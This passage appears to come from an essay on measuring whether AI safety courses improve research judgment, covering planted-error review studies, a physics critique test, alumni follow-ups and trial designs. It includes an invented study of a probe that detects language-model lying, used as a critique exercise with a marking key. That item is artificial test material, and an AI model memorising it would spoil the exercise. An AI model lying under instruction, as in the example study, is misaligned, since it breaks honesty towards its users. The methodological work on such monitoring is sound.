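Reviewers may find few of the planted errors partly because they stop looking when they have seen enough. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in an earlier BMJ experiment with eight planted errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. She objects that the journal treated reviewing as spotting errors, when it also takes interpretation and judgment.

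Her objection is fair, but it doesn't explain everything in the later trial. Reviewers who rejected a paper listed more errors than those who didn't, and they should have listed fewer if stopping early were the main problem. Over 60% of those who rejected the papers noticed that the randomisation was biased, compared with under 40% of the rest. A course can still avoid the problem by telling participants to list every serious flaw and then say which one matters most.

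### Counting false alarms

Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper, which had nine major errors. In the self-taught group 92% did so, and in the face-to-face group 84%, compared with 76% of the untrained. But rejection was the right answer for all three papers, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect record. Including a sound paper would have helped to show whether the training made people better at recognising bad papers or only harsher.

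The remedy is to measure how often people criticise things that are fine:

discrimination = share of real flaws flagged − share of sound features flagged

Someone who flags everything scores 100% − 100% = 0, the same as someone who flags nothing.

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* provides data for both halves of the formula. Early-career reviewers used an online checklist to judge nine items in each of 119 medical trial reports. Two specialists had judged the same 1,071 items and found 421 inadequately reported.

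| | Inadequate items flagged | Adequate items flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual peer review | 19.0% | 20.1% | −1.1 points |
| Early-career reviewers with the checklist | 83.6% | 37.1% | 46.5 points |

The checklist users raised many more false alarms, but they were much better at telling good reporting from bad. The usual reviewers' comments had almost no relation to whether an item was adequate. The comparison is a little unfair to the usual reviewers, who were writing ordinary reviews and may not have considered every item. Much of the checklist users' advantage also came from the checklist itself, so a course that provides a checklist at the final test would need to provide it at the first test too.

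### A physics test of experimental critique

The Physics Lab Inventory of Critical Thinking (PLIC) is a ready-made test for university physics students. *Quantifying critical thinking* (Walsh, Quinn and colleagues, 2019) defines critical thinking as using data and evidence to decide what to trust and what to do, which is close to the definition of research judgment.

Students read about two groups of physicists testing a formula for how fast a weight bounces on a spring. One group times two different weights over and over. The other group times many weights and plots a graph, and its data don't fit the formula until the group adds an extra term. Students say how well each group tested the formula, which features of the data mattered and what the group should do next. Everything they need to know about springs is on the page. In trial interviews, knowledge of physics didn't seem to help or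 hinder them.

Nobody planted a definite error in these experiments, so the scoring relies on agreement with experts. Each of the ten scored questions lets students choose up to three options, and an option's value is the share of 78 physicists who chose it, rounded to the nearest tenth. Then

score = total value of the options chosen / highest total possible with that many options

On one question, 97% of the physicists chose "the difference between the k-values compared to the uncertainty", which is worth 1, and 32% chose the size of the uncertainty, which is worth 0.3. A student who picks both gets full marks. Adding a worthless third option lowers the score only to 1.3/1.4 = 0.93, so students lose very few marks by padding an answer.

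An earlier version, described in Walsh, Quinn and Holmes (2018), *Assessment of critical thinking in physics labs*, penalized bad choices more directly. Students lost a quarter of a point on a question if they picked any option the team classed as "novice". Fewer than 10% of experts had chosen each of these options. But the deduction was the same for one novice option as for two, and no question could score below zero.

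The PLIC's reliability looks poor. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions rank the same people, was 0.54 before a lab course and 0.60 after it. Walsh and colleagues argue that alpha isn't a suitable measure here because the PLIC covers several skills. That may be right, but then a single total score describes a student badly. They couldn't check whether a student gets the same score twice, because everyone who retook the test had taken a lab course in between. But they found that a course's average starting score stayed about the same from semester to semester, which is what matters for comparing groups.

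Among 1,911 students, the average score rose from 5.25 to 5.52 out of 10 over a semester-long lab course, closing about a ninth of the gap with the physicists, who averaged 7.6. Students in more advanced labs started higher (5.69) but did not improve significantly. In the 2018 version, scores did not change significantly at any level, including among 34 graduate students. Walsh and colleagues suspect that advanced students do better mainly because weaker students have left physics.

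What the labs taught did seem to matter. First-year students in labs designed to teach critical thinking finished 0.52 points above others with the same starting score. *Skills-focused lab instruction improves critical thinking skills and experimentation views* (Walsh, Lewandowski and Holmes, 2022) reports on a larger sample of 4,988 students. Those in labs meant to teach experimental skills scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in labs meant to reinforce lectures. Activities in which students made decisions and communicated their work accounted for more than half of that difference. The students weren't randomly assigned, so the difference may instead arise because better teachers prefer this kind of lab. Still, the PLIC can detect a difference between courses, as any such test for an AI safety course would need to.

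The way a question is asked also affects how critical people are. *What influences students' abilities to critically evaluate scientific investigations?* (Heim, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) studied the PLIC and a similar test in ecology. Students called most features of an experiment strengths when they judged it alone, but were more willing to say that one experiment was better when they compared two. One student praised both groups' repeated trials, then preferred the first group because it had done more of them. Heim and colleagues recommend more comparison questions. These probably do draw out more thought, but they also show students where to look, whereas researchers usually have to notice a problem with only one study in front of them.

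### AI systems that find errors

Participants can now get help from AI, and researchers have used planted errors to measure how good that help is. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The BMJ's reviewers had found 29% of the major errors in their first paper, but they reviewed different papers with different errors, so we can't tell from these results how much better the models are.

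The models found all the errors that Litvak first planted. Deleting information made the test harder. In one paper, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions of this kind. A missing baseline is also an omission, so it may be a better test item than a wrong number. Models newer than those Litvak tested in spring and summer 2026 may catch more omissions.

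*FLAWS* (2025) automates the planting as well, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert thousands of errors into scientific papers. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's passed the filters. Nearly all the rest were removed because they were too easy, not because they were invalid. An organiser could use the same method to produce material cheaply, but would have to test it on people, since an error that is too easy for a model may be about right for a newcomer.

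False alarms are a problem here too. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. With its extra reasoning turned off, it made 704 comments and caught 66. Some of the other comments must have been right, because the original papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak didn't check how many.

Course organisers could include AI in the exercise instead of banning it. They could give every participant the same 50 comments from a model and ask which five would change the paper's conclusion. Researchers who use an AI reviewer have to make the same kind of judgment. The planted errors would supply part of the answer key, and experts would have to check the rest of the comments once.

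### A sample item for a safety course

The following study is invented. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity.

> Researchers want to know whether a language model's internal activity reveals when it is lying. They write 200 factual questions and have one small model answer each ten times, five honestly and five under an instruction to lie. They shuffle the 2,000 answers, train a probe on 1,600 and test it on the other 400. They use a separate set of 50 questions to decide which layer of the model to read. The probe labels 94% of the test answers correctly, and retraining it with five random seeds changes this by less than one percentage point. The researchers conclude that probes can reliably detect deception in language models and could replace monitoring of what models write.

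Participants have ten minutes to list the serious flaws and explain how each could affect the conclusion.

| Criticism | Marks |
|---|---|
| *Leaked test set.* Answers to the same question are in both the training and the test data, so the probe may only recognise answers it has seen. | 2 |
| *Missing baseline.* A classifier that reads only the written answers might do just as well. | 2 |
| *Conclusion too wide.* One small model telling factual lies on request says little about other models or other kinds of deception. | 2 |
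| Any of these three without an explanation | 1 |
| "They picked the layer that did best on the test data." | −1 |
| "The result could depend on the random seed." | −1 |
| "Most of the answers may be honest, so 94% means nothing." | −1 |
| Any other criticism that is wrong | −1 |

The leak is the hardest flaw to see, because shuffling data before splitting it is normally good practice. Here, shuffling spreads the ten answers to each question across the training and test data. If a question asks for the capital of Australia, the model will answer "Canberra" when it is honest and perhaps "Sydney" when it lies. The probe can learn those two answers from the training data and recognise them in the test data without detecting anything about lying. The researchers should have kept all ten answers to a question on the same side of the split.

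The three specific false alarms are complaints that often apply to such studies but not to this one. The researchers chose the layer using other questions and tried five seeds, and exactly half of the answers are honest.

Suppose Mira names all three flaws without explaining them and adds six stock complaints that are wrong. She gets 3 − 6 = −3. Tom explains the leak and the missing baseline, makes no other complaints, and gets 2 + 2 = 4. Counting only the flaws found would have put Mira ahead, three to two.

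The size of the penalty determines how sure people should be before they speak up. If a correct criticism earns g marks, a wrong one costs c, and a participant thinks hers has a probability q of being right, she should write it down when

q × g > (1 − q) × c, or q > c / (g + c)

If students gain two marks for explaining a planted flaw and lose one for a false alarm, reporting a suspected flaw raises their expected score when they are more than one-third sure of it. That threshold seems reasonable for a course, since a colleague who is one-third sure of a serious flaw ought to mention it. A heavier penalty would favour students who keep quiet about flaws they suspect.

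The key also needs room for criticisms that its writer didn't plan. For example, a good reader might object that the probe could be detecting the instruction to lie, not the lie itself. That flaw is real and serious, but a grader who followed the key mechanically would take off a mark for it. Before using an item, organisers should give it to a few experienced researchers and add any valid objections they raise to the key.

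A test with only one study is far too short to measure anyone's judgment. A better test would have six such studies, in which the data split, the baseline and the conclusion could each be sound or flawed. If half of these 18 features are flawed, someone who flags six of the nine flawed ones and one of the nine sound ones has a discrimination score of 67% − 11% = 56 percentage points.

### Real flaws and promising directions

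Planted errors may not resemble the ones researchers actually make. Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly across types, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. A planted error can also leave traces, such as a number that no longer matches a table, and participants may learn to look for traces instead of bad reasoning. A partial check is to include some real papers whose mistakes were discovered after publication, if participants haven't heard about those mistakes.

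People may also see flaws more easily in other people's work than in their own. Timmerman and colleagues followed graduate students for a year and found no significant improvement in how they planned controls in their own proposals. Yet one day of training helped the BMJ's reviewers find an extra error in someone else's paper. The studies differ in too many ways to prove this, but a course meant to improve participants' experiments should also check their own plans.

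Seeing a flaw is easier than deciding what to do about it. On the PLIC, the two questions on which students scored lowest both asked what the second group should do next. *Comparing study features is easy but identifying next steps is hard* reports a similar pattern on the ecology test. In the sample item, the best next step is to split the data by question and test the probe again, which takes a few minutes and could make the 94% fall sharply. Organisers could run the experiment and check the ranking of the flaws against how much each correction changes the result.

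A participant who gets all of this right may still be a poor judge of which research to pursue. The first study on a good question often has many flaws, and every flaw in the probe study is fixable. Tom might list them all and conclude that the idea is worthless, while a better researcher might list the same flaws and spend the next three months on probes. An evaluator can ask both whether they would continue, but has no planted answer to mark their replies against.

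## Later research output and comparison with similar applicants

Test designers have no known right answer to whether a promising but flawed project deserves another three months. Many funders prefer to look at what participants do after the course. If alumni publish papers and get research jobs, the course seems to have taught them something, and a paper is harder to exaggerate than a rating of one's own skill.

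Following up on alumni can mislead, because they might have done just as well without the course, and doing well might have little to do with research judgment.

### What three follow-ups counted

BlueDot followed up the 342 people it had accepted onto its 2022 alignment course, using their applications, online profiles and a January 2024 survey. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a mentor, paid an outside consultancy, Arb Research, to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) traced the careers of 101 participants from three camps.

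| | BlueDot | MATS | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| People followed | 342 accepted | 123 who replied | 101 participants |
| What counted | Roughly full-time work on AI safety | Jobs, papers and funding that alumni reported | A first publication on AI or AI safety, apart from the camp project |
| Before and after | 18, then 123 | No starting figure | 0, then 21 |
| Credited to the programme | About 20 | No estimate | 8 |

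The number of BlueDot participants working in AI safety rose by 105, but BlueDot claims to have changed the career direction of only about 20 of them, who had applied with a different career in mind or no plan. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot says the course helped them get there sooner and do better work.

This fairly modest claim still relies on guesswork about what those 20 people would have done without the course. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many people became interested in AI safety for the first time over the next year. If a third of similar people who never took the course had also entered the field by 2024, the course would have caused almost none of the rise. BlueDot could have checked this by looking up, in the same way, the roughly 108 of its 450 applicants who didn't get an offer. It also didn't know in 2022 who did the reading or came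 to the sessions, so some of the 123 may have barely taken the course.

Holton and Yagudin narrowed their 21 new authors to 8, or 7.9% of the 101 participants, by removing people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. They estimate with 70% confidence that 5–10% of participants plausibly become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Sampling error alone would produce about the same range, so their estimate leaves almost no room for mistakes about who would have joined anyway.

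Other ways of counting give very different answers. Four of the 24 people who answered a survey (17%) called the camp pivotal. If none of the people who didn't reply had been converted, the figure would be 1.6%. Counting all 21 new authors gives 21%. The assessors also had ties to the camp, since Arb's directors are alumni, and the camp's organisers commented on a draft. But the assessors published the low 1.6% figure alongside the rest, and they say they could not measure the quality of the research.

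The MATS survey is harder to use because alumni chose whether to answer, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound. The employment figures also look wrong. In the most recent group, all 18 respondents count as working at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models) and 94% count as working at an AI safety organisation, which is possible only if the two categories overlap almost completely.

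The survey's most useful question was how MATS had helped alumni. According to the commentary, connections and a stronger résumé were the most common answers, but in the table the most common is increased research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. These last three help someone get hired without necessarily improving their work, and together they had 75 mentions. "Research or technical skill" also combines judgment with the ability to write code.

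### What goes into a job or a paper

Getting a job in AI safety is a poor independent check on mentor ratings, because hiring depends heavily on who can vouch for a candidate. Hiring managers, research leads and funders told MATS in interviews that having worked with someone, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, was better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers want this evidence because they have few senior people to supervise newcomers and can't risk a bad hire. It may well be the best evidence they can get. But if Mira's mentor thinks highly of her and tells a friend, who then hires her, the mentor's rating and her job both reflect the same opinion.

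To get a job, a fellow also needs an employer with money and someone free to supervise. Two equally good fellows can have different careers because one works on a topic that attracted a large grant that year.

Paper counts have similar problems. Suppose Mira joins a project that her mentor has already scoped, works hard on it and becomes third author of a well-received paper. Tom starts on the monitoring study, finds after two weeks that the effect disappears when he rewords the instructions, and drops it. His next idea works but takes longer than the fellowship. A year later, Mira has a paper and Tom doesn't. A paper count would rank her higher, although Tom made the better decisions, because it leaves out the bad projects that people sensibly abandon.

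Prior ability also matters, because MATS selects the strongest applicants it can find, and many of them would have published somewhere anyway. In an earlier MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Smaller shares said MATS had brought a publication forward by one to six months (14%) or by more than six (10%), and 8% said it had made the quality "much higher". However, the 78% includes respondents who answered only "possibly", which is a weak claim. Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, and the most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which anyone can write.

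Citations at least show that other researchers noticed the work. MATS advertises more than 150 papers by its fellows with over 7,400 citations, an average of just under 50 each, and an h-index of 37, meaning 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations. These numbers cover the whole organisation, including mentors, and a few famous papers can account for most of the citations. People may also cite a paper to use its dataset or correct its mistakes, and a fashionable topic attracts citations faster than a neglected one, even when the neglected one was the better choice.

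All of these outcomes take time to appear. Ryan Kidd of MATS says the programme's most valuable results, such as new organisations and field-defining research, come 6 to 18 months after it ends. In the 2025 survey, 83% of respondents from one earlier group had published, compared with 33% from the most recent, and time probably explains most of that gap. The course may have changed by the time the results arrive. In 2024, BlueDot reported on the careers of its 2022 participants and said its courses had improved a great deal since 2022, with better materials, specially trained facilitators and a record of who attended.

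AI tools now make short projects especially hard to interpret. The people MATS interviewed described teams moving to AI agents that implement entire features on their own. A fellow with such an agent can finish in a week what once took most of a fellowship, so a rise in papers per fellow between 2024 and 2026 would be weak evidence that teaching had improved. The effect on comparisons within a single cohort is less clear. If everyone's code works, differences in output should depend more on who chose a good question and who checked the agent's work. The same interviewees thought that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it. But an agent can also suggest the question, and readers can't tell from a paper whether the fellow rejected several bad suggestions or accepted the first one.

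Output is still some evidence of judgment. Someone who leads four good projects with different collaborators very probably has good judgment, because mentors, funding and luck vary from project to project while judgment stays with the researcher. One paper from a three-month fellowship is much weaker evidence. An evaluator who wants to use output could wait for the first project whose question the alum chose alone, then have it marked like a fellow's plan, with separate marks for the choice of question and the execution. This would take longer than counting papers but come closer to measuring judgment.

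### What the programmes publish

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. The auditor used AI to search for the programmes' claims about their results, then checked each figure against the live page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
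| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for its outcome survey | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

A survey percentage is almost impossible to interpret without a response rate. If 90% of respondents work in AI safety, the true share of alumni who do is 90% if everyone replied, but could be as low as 18% if only one in five did. BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but the audit found no definition of an impactful role and no indication of how many graduates the figure covers.

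The audit covers only what programmes publish, which is less than what they know. According to Kidd, the funder Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but kept the findings private. The audit prompted ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, to publish its own impact assessment, which included a response rate and a cost per outcome. The assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good plans to add one for its next cohort.

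The auditor seems to infer too much from the earlier MATS alumni survey, in which 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor argues that such motivated people would probably have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be taking credit for results that come from selecting them well. That may be true of some, but others might have been willing to work unpaid because they had no other route into the field, and the programme would then have made the most difference to them. The survey can't distinguish these two groups, but a comparison with similar applicants who were turned down could.

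The auditor also points out that filling a job adds to the field only if the employer would otherwise have hired someone worse or no one. This makes judgment more important to a funder. If AI safety has plenty of junior applicants for each post, a course changes little by producing another qualified one, but it is useful if it makes the eventual hire better at choosing projects, even if the number of researchers stays the same.

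### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

The auditor's proposed remedy is to compare applicants whom the programmes already have on file. Competitive programmes score their applicants and reject most of them. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally good, especially since scores are noisy, so a later difference between the two groups is likely to come from the programme. Economists call the full version of this comparison a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study research grants and start-up accelerators.

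An evaluator would take these steps:

1. Choose the outcome and the method of analysis, and publish both before looking at any results. The auditor suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. For judgment, the outcome would have to be a test.
2. Collect the application scores of everyone near the cutoff, admitted or not.
3. Measure the outcome in the same way for both groups. Whoever codes it shouldn't know who got in.
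4. Fit a line through the results of the rejected applicants and another through those of the admitted ones, and see how far apart the lines are at the cutoff.

Suppose a bootcamp admits everyone who scores 70 or more on its application, and a year later gives all its applicants a test of judgment. Test results rise by half a point for each extra point on the application, and the course doesn't cause this rise. The line fitted to rejected applicants' results reaches 50 at the cutoff, and the line for admitted applicants starts at 53, so the estimated effect of the course is 3 points.

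Simply comparing admitted and rejected applicants would greatly exaggerate the course's effect. If admitted applicants averaged 80 on the application and rejected applicants averaged 55, their average test results would be 58 and 42.5. Of that 15.5-point gap, 12.5 points would come from selecting stronger applicants.

The evaluator could also compare only the applicants within a few points of the cutoff, without fitting lines. In the example, including everyone within 4 points would give an estimate of about 5, because the admitted applicants in that window still scored an average of 4 points higher on the application than the rejected ones. Including only those within 1 point would give about 3.5, but there might be only six such applicants.

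This is the design's main weakness. AI safety cohorts are small, and few of their members are near the cutoff. Fitting lines lets the evaluator use people further away, at a price in precision. The price depends on ρ, the correlation between being admitted and the application score, because the more closely the two go together, the harder it is to separate their effects. Compared with random assignment, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

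1 / (1 − ρ²)

When applicants are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, ρ² is 0.75 and the evaluator needs four times as many people. The auditor accepts that most programmes are too small to do this alone and proposes pooling several of them, measuring each applicant's score as its distance from that programme's cutoff. A pooled estimate could show that talent programmes work on average without showing which ones do.

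Another difficulty is that MATS has no single admission cutoff. In summer 2026, applicants who scored high enough could apply to mentors, who then made their own choices. If passing that threshold raised an applicant's chance of a place by 10 percentage points, a fellowship that raised test scores by 3 points would produce a jump of only 0.3 points at the threshold. Dividing the jump by 0.1 recovers the 3-point effect, but detecting a jump ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people. A better option is to compare the last person offered a place on each stream's ranked list with the first person on its waiting list.

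Some applicants who narrowly miss a place also get training later, either as fellows the next year or in a different programme. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants, had applied before. The evaluator should keep near misses who train later in the rejected group, since moving them would leave only the less persistent people in the comparison. Keeping them there means the result shows the effect of getting in the first time, which is smaller than the effect of having any training at all.

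The comparison also provides little evidence about the strongest participants. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes objected that a cohort of 15 exists mostly for its best three, who are far above the cutoff. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme probably makes more difference to those near the cutoff. This is a good answer if the outcome is careers, but it is weak for judgment, because a brilliant applicant who was certain to enter the field could still learn more from a mentor than anyone else in the cohort, and this design would miss it.

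### Ryan Kidd's objections

Kidd thinks independent evaluation would be valuable and says he would fund it if he didn't have an obvious conflict of interest. But he doubts that rigorous comparisons are worth the drawbacks now. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so every cohort matters. Admitting even slightly weaker fellows at random would waste the time of the best mentors, who are volunteers and choose their own fellows. They might leave if MATS assigned them people they didn't want. The results would also take more than a year to arrive.

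This is a convincing argument against randomising places at MATS. A funder who shares Kidd's timelines should care a great deal about mentors' hours, and the information would come late. As the auditor replied, it is a much weaker argument against a near-miss comparison of past cohorts. The admission decisions are already made, no mentor has to take anyone new, and the people rejected in 2023 and 2024 have had time to build careers. MATS says its main aim is to get talented people into the field faster, and an evaluator can compare how long each person took to reach their first role.

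Comparing participants with rejected applicants would still take effort and probably money. Applicants gave their details for a selection decision, so a programme would need their consent or a proper legal assessment before using the scores for research. It could look up jobs and papers without contacting anyone, but these are weak measures of judgment. To measure judgment, it would have to persuade rejected applicants to sit a test, probably by paying them, and they may be reluctant to help a programme that had just turned them down.

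Kidd's second objection is that measurable results may suggest a programme reduced risk when it increased it. AI safety programmes ultimately aim to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe in the near term. His example of a misleading measure is papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models to behave as people want. Researchers still disagree about whether its invention made AI safer, so an evaluator who counted papers on it in 2020 would not know whether they counted for or against a programme.

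He is right, but MATS already relies on proxies when it selects applicants on their application scores and advertises its citations. If the proxies are misleading, leaving out a comparison group doesn't fix them, and the programme also gets credit for its applicants' talent. The objection also applies less to judgment than to impact, because the next ten years won't change whether a fellow noticed that a test set had leaked into the training data.

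Kidd's third point is that good assessors are scarce. Evaluating a safety programme well takes a detailed understanding of new research areas and of strategy, and grantmakers in the field are already struggling to hire people who have it. He suspects that Coefficient Giving's private analyses are better than anything a general evaluator would produce. One commenter disagreed, arguing that knowing what is good for AI safety and knowing how to evaluate a programme are different skills, and that few people in the field have trained in evaluation.

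Different people can supply the two skills. Experts need to spend time once deciding what a good answer looks like. A statistician can then handle the sampling, blinding and analysis without a view on which research agenda is best. Kidd himself suggests having a panel of experts assess fellows' work at the end of the programme. Having the panel also assess work from applicants who narrowly missed selection, without knowing whose was whose, would answer much of the auditor's complaint. Coefficient Giving could also publish its existing analyses, which would require no new assessors.

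### A waiting-list trial

Short courses can use random assignment without permanently turning anyone away. In a waiting-list trial, everyone who qualifies gets a place, but applicants are randomly assigned to take the course first or second. Both groups take the same test at the start and again when the first group finishes. The second group then takes the course. Since the groups initially differ only by chance, a later gap too large to be due to chance must come from the course or the wait.

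The British government recently ran a randomized trial of a course on evaluation. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy 2025* (2025) reports on five days of training, spread over two weeks in July 2025, that prepared civil servants to teach evaluation methods to colleagues. The Task Force randomly assigned 63 people to the July course and 55 to the same course in November. It randomized separately within each department so that no department was concentrated in one group. It published its analysis plan in advance, and 114 of the 118 people completed the final survey.

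| Outcome | Effect of the course | 95% confidence interval | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in delivering training (1 to 5) | +0.84 | 0.60 to 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Colleagues they could ask for advice | +8.0 | 2.2 to 14.0 | 1.25 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | +3 points | −1 to +7 | 0.22 |

The Task Force had decided in advance to judge the course by two primary outcomes, confidence and contacts, and both rose a lot. The summary rounds the 0.84 up to "approximately 1-point". Knowledge was a secondary outcome, and its gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.07, in a test that looked only for improvement).

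The Task Force suggests that knowledge rose little because participants already had about two years of experience. This explains some of the result, but they had answered only about 66% of the questions correctly beforehand, and the report acknowledges that they had room to improve. The interval also extends to about half a standard deviation, so the course may have taught a fair amount that a trial of this size couldn't detect.

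The testing conditions may also have hidden some of the gain. The July group took the final test in silence with an invigilator. The waiting group took it online, up to four weeks later, and nothing stopped them from looking up the answers. Applicants to an AI safety course probably all have a capable model to hand, so this difference could hide the whole gain. Both groups should sit the test under the same supervision.

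The Task Force handled several other details well. Before the course began, it dropped ten knowledge questions that nearly everyone got right in the first survey or that failed to separate strong participants from weak ones. In the final analysis, it kept seven people in the July group who never attended. Leaving them out would have compared people who could spare five days with a waiting group that included people who couldn't. The result of 0.84 is therefore the effect of an invitation, which slightly understates the effect of attending. Dividing it by the 88% who attended gives about 0.95.

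Because of the random assignment, the course almost certainly caused the rise in confidence. But the trial can't show that the more confident people teach better, and the Task Force recommends more objective measures next time. If an AI safety course copied this design but kept its usual survey, its organizers would learn only whether it makes people feel better prepared. Counting papers has a similar problem. If fellows publish more than equally good applicants who are still waiting, the fellowship caused the extra papers, but it may have done so by supplying a mentor who picked the questions rather than by improving the fellows' judgment.

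A waiting-list comparison ends when the second group starts the course, so it can use a test given on the last day of the first group's course but can't follow careers for 18 months. People promised a place in November may also put off reading they would otherwise have done in July, which would make the course look better than it is. People on the waiting list also have less reason to answer a second survey, and if only the keenest of them do, the course will look worse than it is.

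Small organisations have run broadly similar trials. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work in animal protection, ran a pre-registered randomised trial of an online course lasting about nine weeks. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes the results as inconclusive because of methodological difficulties. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches workshops on reasoning, randomised admission for 32 applicants. A year later, the 15 who got in showed no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise. With groups that small, the trial had a good chance of detecting only effects of about one standard deviation or more, so the result rules out little besides very large effects. CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study* followed workshop participants without a control group and acknowledges that this raises methodological concerns.

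### How many people a trial needs

The number depends on the size of the gain the organisers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of d standard deviations, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For a gain of 0.3 standard deviations, that comes to 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 per group. On the MATS taste test, where scores seem to have a standard deviation of about 9 points, a gain of that size would be 2.7 points.

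A test at the start reduces the required sample size, n, because it accounts for some of the differences between people that have nothing to do with the course. If scores before and after the course have a correlation of r, the organisers can multiply n by (1 − r²). A correlation of 0.6 reduces n from 175 to about 112. A correlation of 0.78, the reliability estimated for the taste test, would reduce it to 69.

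If a fifth of the people don't come back for the second test, the organisers have to start with 140 in each group to finish with 112. A noisy test increases the number needed even more. When its reliability is 0.5, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in the skill appears as only 0.21 in the scores, and a trial without a pre-test needs twice as many people. Participants who share a discussion group also learn from the same facilitator and from each other, so their results aren't fully independent. With eight people to a discussion group, and 5% of the variation in scores lying between discussion groups, the course side needs 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35 times as many people, or about 152 instead of 112.

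A bootcamp the size of ARENA can't reach these sample sizes in one run. If its 26 participants were compared with 26 similar people on a waiting list, and the pre-test correlated at 0.6, the smallest gain it could reliably detect would be about 0.62 standard deviations, or between 5 and 6 points on the taste test, which would be impressive for five weeks. To detect a gain of 0.3, ARENA would have to combine five runs, which would take most of two years at its recent pace, and keep the curriculum and test roughly the same throughout. A near-miss comparison would need about 1,400 applicants spread evenly around the cutoff, four times the 350 people needed for a randomised trial without a pre-test, but ARENA had 571 applications in total.

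BlueDot is in a much better position. It has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, an average of over 2,000 a year, so two groups of 112 would be about a tenth of a typical year's intake. Its technical course is short, so asking half of the applicants to start a few weeks later would inconvenience them very little. With a few hundred more people, BlueDot could also randomly assign them to different versions of the course. For example, one group could predict the results of experiments every week while another spent the same time reading papers.
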